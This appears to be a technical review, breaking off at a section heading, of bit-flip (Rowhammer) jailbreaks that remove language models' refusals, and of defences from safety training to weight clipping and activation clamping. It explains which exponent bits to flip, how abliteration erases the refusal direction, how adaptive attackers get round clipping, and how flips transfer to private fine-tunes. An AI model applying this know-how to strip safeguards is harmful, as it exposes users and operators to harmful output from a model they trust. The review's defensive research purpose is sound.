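# Defences against bit-flip jailbreaks of language models, and why they only partly work

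## How a few flipped bits remove a model's refusals

In a bit-flip jailbreak, an attacker changes a few of the bits in a computer's memory that hold a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The model then answers harmful requests that it used to refuse, but otherwise works normally. The prompts look ordinary, and the copy of the model on disk does not change. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated the attack. Its October 2025 revision includes a working attack on a real graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

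Defences exist at every stage from a model's training to the memory chip that holds it, but engineers built most of them to catch accidental memory errors, to stop attackers from wrecking a model's accuracy, or to resist cleverly worded prompts. A defence that does any of those jobs well may still do little against a bit-flip jailbreak, which barely changes the model's accuracy and needs no clever wording.

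### Weights, safety training and refusal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It combines the tokens so far with its weights, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, adjusting them gradually until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Pre-training makes the model fluent and knowledgeable but does not teach it to refuse requests.

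Models learn to refuse during safety training, which comes after pretraining. In the simplest form, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights to make those answers likely. Most of the prompts are everyday ones, but some are harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Many developers add further rounds of training based on preferences between answers. The resulting refusals tend to follow a formula, which *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability.

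A refusal is the text that a model's weights make most likely after a harmful request, and the same weights also help answer questions about cooking or tax. An attacker can therefore try to remove refusals by changing weights, but it is hard to do so without damaging other answers. In early trials, Coalson and colleagues aimed only to make a model begin its answer with agreement. Some of the altered models agreed and then refused a sentence later, and others repeated the word "sure" endlessly. The attack worked properly only once they chose flips that favoured a full harmful answer and rejected flips that made ordinary answers worse.

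### How a computer stores a weight

A computer holds each weight as a short row of bits, each of them 0 or 1. Large models commonly use 16 bits per weight. In the float16 format the first bit gives the sign, the next five give the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and the last ten give the mantissa, which fills in the digits. If s is the sign bit, e the exponent bits read as a whole number from 0 to 31, and m the mantissa bits read as a whole number from 0 to 1023, then, apart from a few special cases at the two ends of e, the weight is

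(−1)^s × (1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

Take the weight −0.1094, an example from Coalson and colleagues. A single flip can do very different things to it:

| | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 01011 (e = 11) | 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2^−4 = −0.1094 |
| One mantissa bit flipped | 1 | 01011 (e = 11) | 1110000000 | −1.875 × 2^−4 = −0.1172 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 1 | 11011 (e = 27) | 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2^12 = −7168 |

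The mantissa flip changes the weight by less than a hundredth, too little to notice. The top exponent bit adds 16 to e when it is set, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. That bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in size. Most weights are much smaller than that, so a single flip can enlarge almost any weight in the model by this factor. Flipping one of the lower exponent bits changes the weight by a smaller factor of 256, 16, 4 or 2.

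Bit flips have different effects in other number formats, two of which Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) compare in *TFL*. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with more exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits, flipping the top exponent bit can turn a weight into infinity, which may make the calculation fail. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and the stored number stays between −128 and 127 whichever bit flips, so an attacker typically needs more flips to have much effect.

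One weight among billions can matter because the model uses it again for every token. Each weight multiplies one number from the previous layer, and the product is added to thousands of others. If that weight grows from a tenth to several thousand, it can dominate the sum, and every later layer works from the distorted result. A random flip usually does nothing or makes the model produce nonsense, so the attacker looks for the rare flips that push the model towards answering instead of refusing. When Coalson and colleagues analysed which flips did this best in one model, exponent bits made up more than 94% of the top candidates.

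It is less clear what the flips do inside the model. Earlier research, which *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews, traced refusal in chat models to a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Removing that direction removes the refusals, although in newer models refusal occupies several directions. Bit flips seem to leave the direction mostly intact. In the models that Coalson and colleagues attacked and then examined, it was nearly as strong as before, and harmful prompts still produced activations quite separate from those of harmless ones. The researchers guess that the flips strengthen whatever leads to an answer, and so override the refusal signal without erasing it. If that is right, a monitor that only checks whether the refusal signal has disappeared would probably miss the attack.

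### Rowhammer

An attacker needs a hardware fault to flip a bit in somebody else's memory, and the best-known one is Rowhammer. Computers and GPUs keep their working data in DRAM, chips that store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows and their charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Accessing a row also slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that accesses one row very often can drain a cell in a neighbouring row before its next refresh, which flips the bit. The program can do this without accessing the victim's data or having special privileges, which makes Rowhammer a security problem. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the team that first studied the effect in depth, reports that they found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The problem grew as manufacturers packed cells closer together, and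 Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, estimates that the newest chips need only around 10,000 accesses to flip a bit when they have no countermeasures. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. At the time nobody was actively exploiting the flaw, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

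### What the attacker needs

Rowhammer by itself only makes errors. Turning errors into a jailbreak takes four things, and a defender can try to deny each of them.

The attacker has to know the weights, or something close to them, to work out in advance which flips would remove the refusals. Many services run open models, whose weights anyone can download. The copy doesn't have to match exactly. Coalson and colleagues chose flips on an earlier version of the open model Tulu 3, from before its last stage of safety training, and applied them to the finished model. They got harmful answers to 70.4% of harmful requests, compared with 86.8% when they chose the flips on the finished model. The figure was 49.1% between Vicuna and Llama 2, which share their design and pre-training but not their later training, and below 20% for less closely related pairs. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes another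 attack that needs only the model's architecture, in a setting where the operator keeps the weights secret.

The attack also needs memory cells that flip. Most do not, and a weak cell generally flips in only one direction. Coalson and colleagues found just ten weak cells in the memory they tested on an A6000 GPU, and only two of those were where a flip could change a weight by much. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of GPU, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. Error-correcting memory (ECC) was off for that count, though some errors got past ECC as well. Lin, Qu and colleagues used the flips to crash GPUs and gain administrator rights, not to jailbreak a model, but their result still weakens any defence that relies on weak cells being rare in GPU memory.

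The victim's weights also have to lie in those weak cells at the right moment. In practice, the attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the victim's model and influence where the model's data goes. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, told its sites to deal first with GPUs that several users share when it passed on NVIDIA's advice about *GPUThor*.

Finally, the flips have to persist. They exist only in working memory, so reloading the model from an intact file erases them. An operator who notices something odd will reload it, which gives the attacker a strong reason to keep the model's ordinary answers good.

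Arranged in the order in which a model passes through them, from training to hardware, the places where a defender can step in look like this:

| Stage | What the defender does | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Trains refusals that survive more damage | A short list of flips that is enough |
| Weight storage | Limits how far one bit can move a weight; spreads out or guards the sensitive weights | Large effects from single flips, and certainty about where to aim |
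| Prompting and output | Adds safety prompts, steers the choice of tokens, filters answers | The step from altered weights to a harmful answer |
| Runtime checks | Compares the weights with a trusted record and reloads them | Flips that stay in place |
| Access to memory | Keeps strangers off the GPU and controls where data goes | The victim's weights in weak cells |
| Memory hardware | Refreshes threatened rows and corrects errors | Cells that flip at all |

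### What the attack achieves against an undefended model

*PRISONBREAK* supplies the baseline figures for judging most of these defences. Coalson and colleagues tested ten open models from five families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, before and after the attack. A classifier, itself a trained model, labelled each answer harmful or not harmful. The attack success rate is the share of answers labelled harmful. To see what else had changed, they also measured the models' accuracy on a small selection of ordinary tests in subjects such as general knowledge and school mathematics.

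Before any bits were flipped, the models gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the requests on average. After 5 to 25 flips, the average was 89.6%, and individual models ranged from 80% to 98%. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on average, but by 5.6 points on school mathematics, where one model lost 12. An operator who tested arithmetic might therefore notice a change that an operator who tested general knowledge would not. Larger models were not reliably safer, and the attack had its highest success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model.

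These results come from a simulation in which the attacker could flip any bit at all, and Coalson and colleagues present them as an upper bound. For the test on the A6000 they had to make do with what the hardware offered. ECC was off, and the attacker and the victim shared the GPU under conditions that favoured the attacker. They took one model from each family:

| Model | Success rate before attack | Simulated attack | Attack on real GPU | Change in accuracy on real GPU |
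|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 12.0% | 94.3% | 91.2% | −2.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1% | 85.5% | 77.4% | −2.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 86.8% | 70.4% | −6.0 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.2% | 86.8% | 81.1% | −2.7 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.8% | 93.1% | 69.2% | −2.4 points |

The drop from simulation to hardware is modest, considering that every flip in the last two columns came from the same two memory cells. The GPU-sharing software moved the idle model out of memory and back in between flips, which let the attacker reuse each cell on a different weight.

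The attack success rate can overstate how much harm an attack makes possible. For comparison, Coalson and colleagues also ran a cruder bit-flip attack, adapted from earlier work on image classifiers, which scored 67.3%. Many of its "harmful" answers were nonsense, with an agreeable opening followed by the same word over and over. The classifier tended to count these as harmful, probably because they contained no refusal. The answers from *PRISONBREAK* itself were mostly coherent, so this problem affects its own figures less. It can also distort tests of defences. If a defence leaves an attacked model producing nonsense, the classifier may record a success for the attacker even though the answers are useless for causing harm. A success rate therefore means little without a measure of whether the model still works and, preferably, a look at the answers.

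Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that flipping one well-chosen bit in a compressed model led to harmful content in 91.2% of their samples. In the same experiments the model's accuracy fell to about 5%, while random flips left it at 57%. Because the flip broke the model, this is not a bit-flip jailbreak in the sense that matters here. Guo and colleagues cite an attack that cripples a 14-billion-parameter model with a single flip. An attacker needs more flips to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact, whether the aim is a jailbreak or another precise change. The attack that Guo and colleagues built, which plants false answers to chosen questions, takes up to 50.

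### How it differs from a prompt jailbreak and from fine-tuning

Most jailbreaks work through the prompt. The attacker words a request, or adds a string of odd characters to it, so that the model fails to refuse. In tests by Coalson and colleagues on the same ten models, GCG, a well-known prompt method from 2023, scored 51.9% on average. The comparison somewhat favours bit flips, since GCG had to use a single added string for all requests, and it doesn't cover the prompt attacks of 2026. A more important difference than the score is that a prompt jailbreak affects only one conversation, has to be repeated each time, and leaves text that a filter can inspect. After a bit-flip jailbreak, a plain request from any user is enough until somebody reloads the model, and a filter that looks for suspicious prompts won't detect it.

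Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can also remove refusals, and it is far easier than Rowhammer for somebody who holds the weights. A handful of harmful examples is enough, and *Fool's Gold* mentions a method that needs only one unlabelled prompt. Harmless examples can work too. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), training on them cut the safety scores of open models by more than 60% on average and also weakened closed commercial models. Other methods edit the refusal direction out of the weights without any training. The version that Coalson and colleagues tried changed between 0.7 and 23.4 billion parameters, depending on the model, which is far more than anyone could change with Rowhammer. It reached 79.8%, less than was achieved by flipping 25 bits or fewer.

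Someone who only wants harmful text from an open model has no reason to attack memory, because they can download the model and strip out its refusals at home. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) argue in *FATCAT* that the attack matters when a model is tied to a particular machine, either because its weights are secret or because it controls what the machine does. They removed refusals from two models of about one billion parameters on small edge computers, using electromagnetic pulses from a coil held close to the chips. This requires physical access but no login. A single pulse while the weights were loading could cut refusals by half or more, and the damage persisted after the first answer. The attack also matters for a hosted service, where it alters a model that many other people use and trust, while the company providing it believes it is running the safe version.

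### Why a defence has to face an attacker who knows about it

Suppose a researcher finds 20 bit flips that jailbreak a model, then adds a defence and finds that the same 20 flips no longer work. This doesn't show that the defence succeeds, because the researcher chose those flips for the model without the defence. Almost any change to the model, or even a different instruction at the top of the prompt, can stop such a finely tuned set from working. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so the failure of one set of 20 is very little evidence that other sets would fail.

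The better test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses the flips with it in mind. The two tests can give very different results. One defence that Coalson and colleagues examined keeps every weight within its original range. It cut the average attack success rate on three models from 87.2% to 9.6%, about the rate they measured on unattacked models. When they used only flips that kept the weights within that range, the rate rose to 70.2%. They had to search for flips again, but an attacker can do this offline, and they estimated that it takes around nine days on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same problem in research on prompt attacks, where jailbreak defences failed once the attacks were adapted to them.

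The result of an adaptive test depends on which bits the attacker can flip. Coalson and colleagues ran theirs in simulation, where the attacker could flip any bit of the model. On their real GPU, the only two useful memory cells flipped the top exponent bit, which causes the kind of jump in a weight's size that a limit on weights cuts off. The defence might have held there, because the attacker had no other useful bits to flip. *GPUThor* later produced a hundred thousand flips per gigabyte on the same type of GPU, which would give an attacker far more choice.

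## Safety training and how many flips it costs an attacker

Developers can first try to resist bit-flip jailbreaks during training. If refusals depended on more of the weights, an attacker would have to flip more bits to remove them, and each extra flip would require getting another weight into a weak memory cell. Coalson and colleagues attacked ten models whose developers had trained them in different ways, so their results provide some evidence on whether the usual kinds of safety training differ in how many flips an attacker needs.

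### Supervised and preference training

All ten models went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The three Vicuna models had no further training, but the other seven also had preference training, which is based on comparisons between answers. One form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second model learns to score answers and the first learns to produce answers that score highly. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the model learns directly from the comparisons, without a scoring model.

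| Model | Training after pre-training | Flips | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Supervised | 5 | 94.3% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Supervised | 12 | 93.1% |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | Supervised | 20 | 90.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Supervised, DPO | 13 | 86.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Supervised, RLHF | 25 | 86.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Supervised, RLHF | 18 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised, RLHF, DPO | 20 | 86.8% |
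| Llama 3 70B | Supervised, RLHF, DPO | 18 | 98.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Supervised, RLHF, DPO | 25 | 80.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | Supervised, RLHF, DPO | 25 | 93.1% |

The Vicuna models took between 5 and 20 bit flips to jailbreak, with an average of about 12. The other models took between 13 and 25, with an average of about 21. Coalson and colleagues attribute the difference to preference training, though they call the added resistance marginal.

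Even that conclusion may be too strong. One side of the comparison consists of three models from one family, and their refusals were weak before any flips. They gave harmful answers to 11% to 18% of requests, compared with 1% to 14% for the others. The table's figures for Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 allow a fairer comparison, because the two share their design and pre-training. At 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 took 25 flips and Vicuna 12, as the theory predicts, but at 13 billion the order reversed, with Llama 2 taking 18 and Vicuna 20.

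The number of flips is an imprecise measure, because it depends a good deal on where the attacker stops, and also on the hardware. On Llama 2 7B, the first ten flips raised the success rate from 1.3% to 62.9%, and the last five added only about 5 points. Vicuna 7B v1.3 needed 5 flips in simulation but 19 on a real GPU. The four models with preference training needed 20 to 25 on the GPU, so the gap between them and Vicuna almost disappeared.

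To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to attack the same model before and after that training and compare how many flips each attack needs. Tulu 3 is public in both forms, but Coalson and colleagues used the pair to study the transfer of flips between models instead.

Experiments with harmful fine-tuning, which also changes a model's weights, give little reason to expect that extra safety training of the ordinary kind would help much. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama 2 7B to refuse another 10,000 harmful questions and then fine-tuned it on harmful answers. In every setting they tried, it ended up at least as harmful as the version without the extra refusals. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared models that had only been pre-trained with their finished versions. After tampering, the finished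 Qwen3 models were less harmful than the pre-trained ones, but the finished Llama 3 models were more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers of every kind, including harmful ones. If the effect can reverse between two model families, a comparison of Vicuna with all the other models is weak evidence about its cause.

### Model size

Coalson and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and the number of flips needed to jailbreak it. Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the number rose for Vicuna v1.5 and fell for Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed 18 flips out of more than a trillion bits, even though the researchers searched it less thoroughly than the others to save time. Earlier bit-flip research on smaller networks did find that larger ones held up better, and extra parameters could give a model spare capacity that absorbs damage. Similarly,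 Hossain and colleagues found that models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with through harmful fine-tuning as their 8-billion-parameter relatives.

### How much private fine-tuning hides

An operator might instead take an open model, train it further and keep the result private. That hides the exact weights, but flips chosen on one model can still work on a close relative:

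| Flips chosen on | Applied to | What the two share | Success rate before attack | With transferred flips | With flips chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B before preference training | Tulu 3 8B | Everything except preference training | 8.2% | 70.4% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Design and pre-training | 1.3% | 49.1% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Design | 18.2% | 19.5% | 93.1% |
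| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Training methods, but not size | 13.8% | 16.4% | 93.1% |

The transferred flips worked well in the first two rows. Measured as the rise over the unattacked model, they kept about four fifths of their effect on Tulu 3 and more than half on Llama 2. They did almost nothing in the last two rows, where the rates are within three points of those for the unattacked models.

A private fine-tune of an open model resembles the first two rows. The Llama 2 result is probably the harder test of the attack, because two teams trained those models separately from a common starting point, while many operators start from a finished chat model and change it only a little. Private fine-tuning therefore seems to hide some of the weak points but leave enough for a useful attack. However, each row covers only one pair of models, and none of the fine-tuning was meant to move the weak points.

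A failed attempt may also go unnoticed, because the transferred flips changed accuracy by less than two points in all four experiments. An attacker who can derive flips from several public models related to the target could therefore try one set after another.

*NeuroStrike* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues) reports a similar result for a coarser attack, which switches off neurons (the individual units inside a layer) that are much more active on harmful prompts. Switching off the neurons identified in one model also worked on related models. The success rate rose from 25.1% to 78.5% on 11 fine-tuned versions, and from 41.5% to 77.7% on five models trained on a larger model's outputs. Switching off neurons is a bigger change than flipping 25 bits, but the result suggests that the parts of a model responsible for refusals tend to stay where they are during later training.

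### The refusal direction

Several newer training methods try to protect refusals by protecting the refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. They average each set, giving μ_harmful and μ_harmless. The refusal direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

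r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The further a prompt's activations point along r, the more likely the model is to refuse. An attacker who holds the weights can remove the direction with one calculation, known as abliteration. Each matrix of weights W that adds to the model's running activations becomes

W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix. The new matrix can no longer write anything along r.

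Bit flips, by contrast, leave the direction mostly intact. Coalson and colleagues measured how closely the activations for harmful requests aligned with r at every layer of Vicuna 13B. Abliteration reduced the alignment to zero and the prompt attack GCG lowered it, while the bit flips hardly changed it. In the last layer of Qwen2 7B, GCG and abliteration also mixed the activations for harmful and harmless prompts together, but the bit flips did not.

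Each analysis covers a single model, so other sets of flips may not work this way. But if most do, training that makes the refusal direction hard to remove protects something that a bit-flip attacker can leave intact. Such training could still help if it also happens to spread refusals over more weights.

### Training that protects the refusal direction

The simplest such method trains models to write longer refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that the direction is easy to find because refusals are short and nearly identical. They fine-tuned three small models on 5,711 ordinary exchanges and 4,289 harmful requests with extended refusals. Each extended refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical explanation. After abliteration, the retrained models refused 91%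 to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models. The drawbacks were longer refusals, a drop of about one point on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and slightly worse perplexity.

It is hard to predict how well extended refusals would resist bit flips. They should be harder to remove because the refusal no longer depends on the first few words of the answer. But the model already begins by discussing the topic, so an attacker would only have to stop it from refusing afterwards.

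*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a training method called ART. At each training step, ART abliterates the layer where this does the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that harmful text becomes unlikely even in the damaged model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did not change the success rate of harmful fine-tuning. On a smaller model, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model began to refuse 11% of harmless instructions.

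Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a newer method, *INSEP*, which aims to remove the difference an attacker looks for by training a model until its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along r. Extra terms in the training objective keep the model's answers and refusals as they were. They compared seven defences on eight models, using four kinds of abliteration and one attack that forces the model to continue from an agreeable opening. *INSEP* had the best average score on all eight models. The score also accounts for evasive and garbled answers, which a harm classifier alone would count as safe. They did not test fine-tuning.

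Nobody has published a test of extended refusals, ART or *INSEP* against bit flips.

### Training that resists fine-tuning

An older line of research tries to stop people from fine-tuning the refusals out of open models. The best-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It searches for weights θ that stay safe after an attack, by minimising

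a × (average harmfulness of attack(θ) over many simulated attacks) + b × (loss of ordinary ability in θ)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. At each step, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 64 steps, measures how far the copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do so less.

TAR works better for suppressing specialist knowledge about weapons than for preserving refusals. In the refusal tests, five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B had an average success rate of 72.5% without TAR and 63.9% with it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Kuo and colleagues later measured a larger drop, from 68% to 47% on MMLU. They also found that, before any attack, the TAR model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench was 29%, compared with 7% for the original model.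 Abliteration succeeded on 26% of requests in one of their experiments and 83% in another on the same model and test set, so the protection seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising, which aims to destroy the information that a model would use to write harmful text. It trains the model to keep predicting harmless text well, to predict harmful text badly, and to make its activations for harmful text look like random noise. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the defended Llama 2 7B scored 0.12 or 0.13 for harmfulness, compared with more than 0.7 without the defence, and it lost only about a point on MMLU. But they could break the defence with a higher learning rate, more data or harmful questions from a different collection. When Kuo and colleagues retested it on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning succeeded 75.8% of the time,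 compared with 76.6% without the defence.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers, which act on the harmful answer and do not rely on a refusal. Training pushes the activations that accompany harmful text away from their usual values, so that the output breaks down if the model starts to write such text. This hardly affects ordinary conversation, for which Tamirisa and colleagues measured a score of 8.0 out of 10, against 8.1 for the original model. Circuit breakers did well against prompt attacks, but Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate by altering the numbers that represent the input tokens, which no ordinary user can do. Tamirisa and colleagues recorded a success rate of 84.8% after fine-tuning, worse than for the model with ordinary safety training. According to Brugere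 and colleagues, circuit breakers withstand the removal of one refusal direction but fail when an attacker removes several.

In the broadest comparison so far, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open models, including versions with TAR and circuit breakers. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model and one altered the input's internal representation. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, a condition that also suits bit-flip jailbreaks. For every model, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuit breakers made no real difference. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before the attack, the TAR model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the original.

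No published work tests TAR, representation noising or circuit breakers against bit flips either, and their results on fine-tuning don't reliably predict how they would do. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while a bit-flip attack changes a few by a lot, so a model could resist one and not the other. A fair test would need an attacker who adapts to the defence, as *Fool's Gold* argues for fine-tuning defences.

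All of these methods start from a model that has already learned harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes such material from the pre-training data, and its models withstood more harmful fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried. This approach is attractive against bit flips because flipping 25 bits can hardly teach a model anything new, though it can release knowledge the model already has. However, developers have to filter the data before pre-training, and filtering only suits topics that they can identify in advance and do without. It would not stop an altered model from writing threats or fraudulent emails, which take little specialist knowledge.

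### Retraining for tolerance of bit errors

Researchers have also tried retraining image classifiers to keep their outputs correct when bit flips corrupt some weights. Coalson and colleagues describe two approaches. One trains the network to work with very coarse weights, as small as a single bit each, so that no flip can change a weight by much. The other adds small classifiers partway through the network, so that it can produce an answer before distorted activations reach the end.

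Both require retraining. That is manageable for the image models in earlier bit-flip studies, which had at most 87 million parameters, but expensive for language models with billions. Adding classifiers to a language model would also take substantial redesign. Coalson and colleagues tested only cheaper defences, and no published results show whether error-tolerant retraining preserves refusals. Such retraining usually aims to preserve accuracy, so a model could pass every test of error tolerance and still lose its refusals.

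A developer could train refusals to withstand bit flips directly by replacing the simulated fine-tuning in TAR's objective with simulated bit flips. None of the work described here has tried this, and the compute required is one likely reason. One search on a 7-billion-parameter model takes nine GPU-days. Running a new search for each of the 100 training steps that Tamirisa and colleagues used for refusals would therefore take about 900 GPU-days, which is too much for most university groups but not for a company that trains its own models. A quicker, cruder search would need less compute, but it would train the model only against a weaker attacker than it might face.

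## Limiting how far a flipped bit can move a weight or activation

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still try to limit the damage from each flip. Many flips in a float16 model work by making a weight hundreds or thousands of times larger. Software can cap the weights before the model uses them, or cap the resulting activations. A developer can also store the weights in a format that cannot represent very large numbers.

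### Clamping activations

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) introduced Ranger, the best-known cap on activations, in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. They built it for image classifiers and steering networks for self-driving cars, where a stray particle can corrupt a number during a calculation. Before deployment, the developer runs a sample of the training data through the network (20% in their tests) and records the largest value that each activation layer produces. A check added after those layers then replaces any larger value with the recorded maximum. If the maximum is 10 and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026, the next layer receives 10. That is still wrong, but networks usually tolerate small errors. In one test, a fault changed a predicted steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91.

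Across six image classifiers, Ranger cut the share of random faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. It did not reduce accuracy and added about 0.5% to the computation. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that at most one random fault would occur per run and that error correction protected the memory. A Rowhammer attacker corrupts the memory itself and chooses which bits to flip, and the flips persist for every later answer.

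Coalson and colleagues adapted Ranger to language models, which consist of a few dozen similar blocks of layers stacked on top of each other. They recorded the range of each block's outputs on part of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and clamped the outputs to that range. They tested the result on three models, alongside a cap on weights:

| Model | Before attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, Ranger | Attack, weight clipping | Adaptive attack, weight clipping |
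|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 12.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 12.6% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 1.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.4% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| Average | 7.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |

Ranger made no difference, probably because its bounds were far too loose. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few of a model's activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B they occur in two fixed positions, mainly at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input, and the model cannot work without them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described them as pervasive in language models. A bound on a whole block has to allow the largest normal value. If that value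 is 1,000 and most of the others are around 1, a flip can make an ordinary activation several hundred times larger without reaching the bound.

A separate bound for each position would be tighter. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence, with a bound for each channel (a group of related activations), on six 8-bit networks, five for images and one for speech. The paper's attack, which aims to destroy a network's accuracy, still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on five of the networks. On the sixth, its success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. Ordinary Ranger again had no effect, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips activations to nearly the same range.

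Tighter bounds might work better against a jailbreak, but a jailbroken model may be able to answer harmful questions without any activation leaving the normal range. The developer sets the bounds by observing the model as it answers ordinary questions, and answering harmful ones is a similar task.

*Aegis*, a defence published in 2023, adds small classifiers to an image network so that it can answer early, before distorted activations spread. This suits a network that produces one label per image and can stop as soon as it is confident. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens for every token it writes, so each added classifier would have a much harder task. Computing each new token also requires every layer's results for the earlier ones. If the model stopped early on one token, it would have to fill in the skipped layers' results before it could use those layers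 on the next.

### Clipping weights

To clip weights, an operator records the smallest and largest weight in each layer of the intact model. Before each answer, software moves any weight outside that range to the nearest limit. This method requires only two stored numbers per layer and no retraining, but the software has to check every weight each time. Coalson and colleagues adapted the idea from weight reconstruction, a 2020 defence for quantised image models that derives its limits from averages over nearby weights.

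Suppose the largest weight in a layer has magnitude 0.5 and a flip changes another weight from −0.1094 to −7168. Clipping moves the flipped weight to −0.5, which is still more than four times its original size but too small to overwhelm the other terms in the layer's sums. Clipping was enough to disable the flips that Coalson and colleagues had chosen for the undefended models.

The adaptive attacker stayed within each layer's limits and regained most of the success rate, losing just two points on Qwen2 1.5B. The limits never block flips that shrink a weight towards zero, and they leave plenty of room for growth because most weights are much smaller than the largest one in their layer. A weight of 0.001 can grow 256 times to 0.256 and still be within a limit of 0.5. Even against the undefended models, almost two thirds of the chosen flips changed a weight by a factor of 256, so the adaptive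 attacker did not need an entirely new kind of flip.

Coalson and colleagues do not report how many flips the adaptive attacker used, so it is unclear how much clipping helps. If an attack that had needed 20 flips needed 50 to stay within the limits, clipping would still help on memory with few weak cells. If it still needed only 20, clipping would only force the attacker to repeat the search.

An earlier test of weight reconstruction had a similar result. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier, meaning a hidden rule that makes it mislabel any image containing a certain pattern. Weight reconstruction cut the attack's success rate from 91.46% to 32.89%, but an attacker who knew about the defence reached 94.04%.

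### How permitted changes add up

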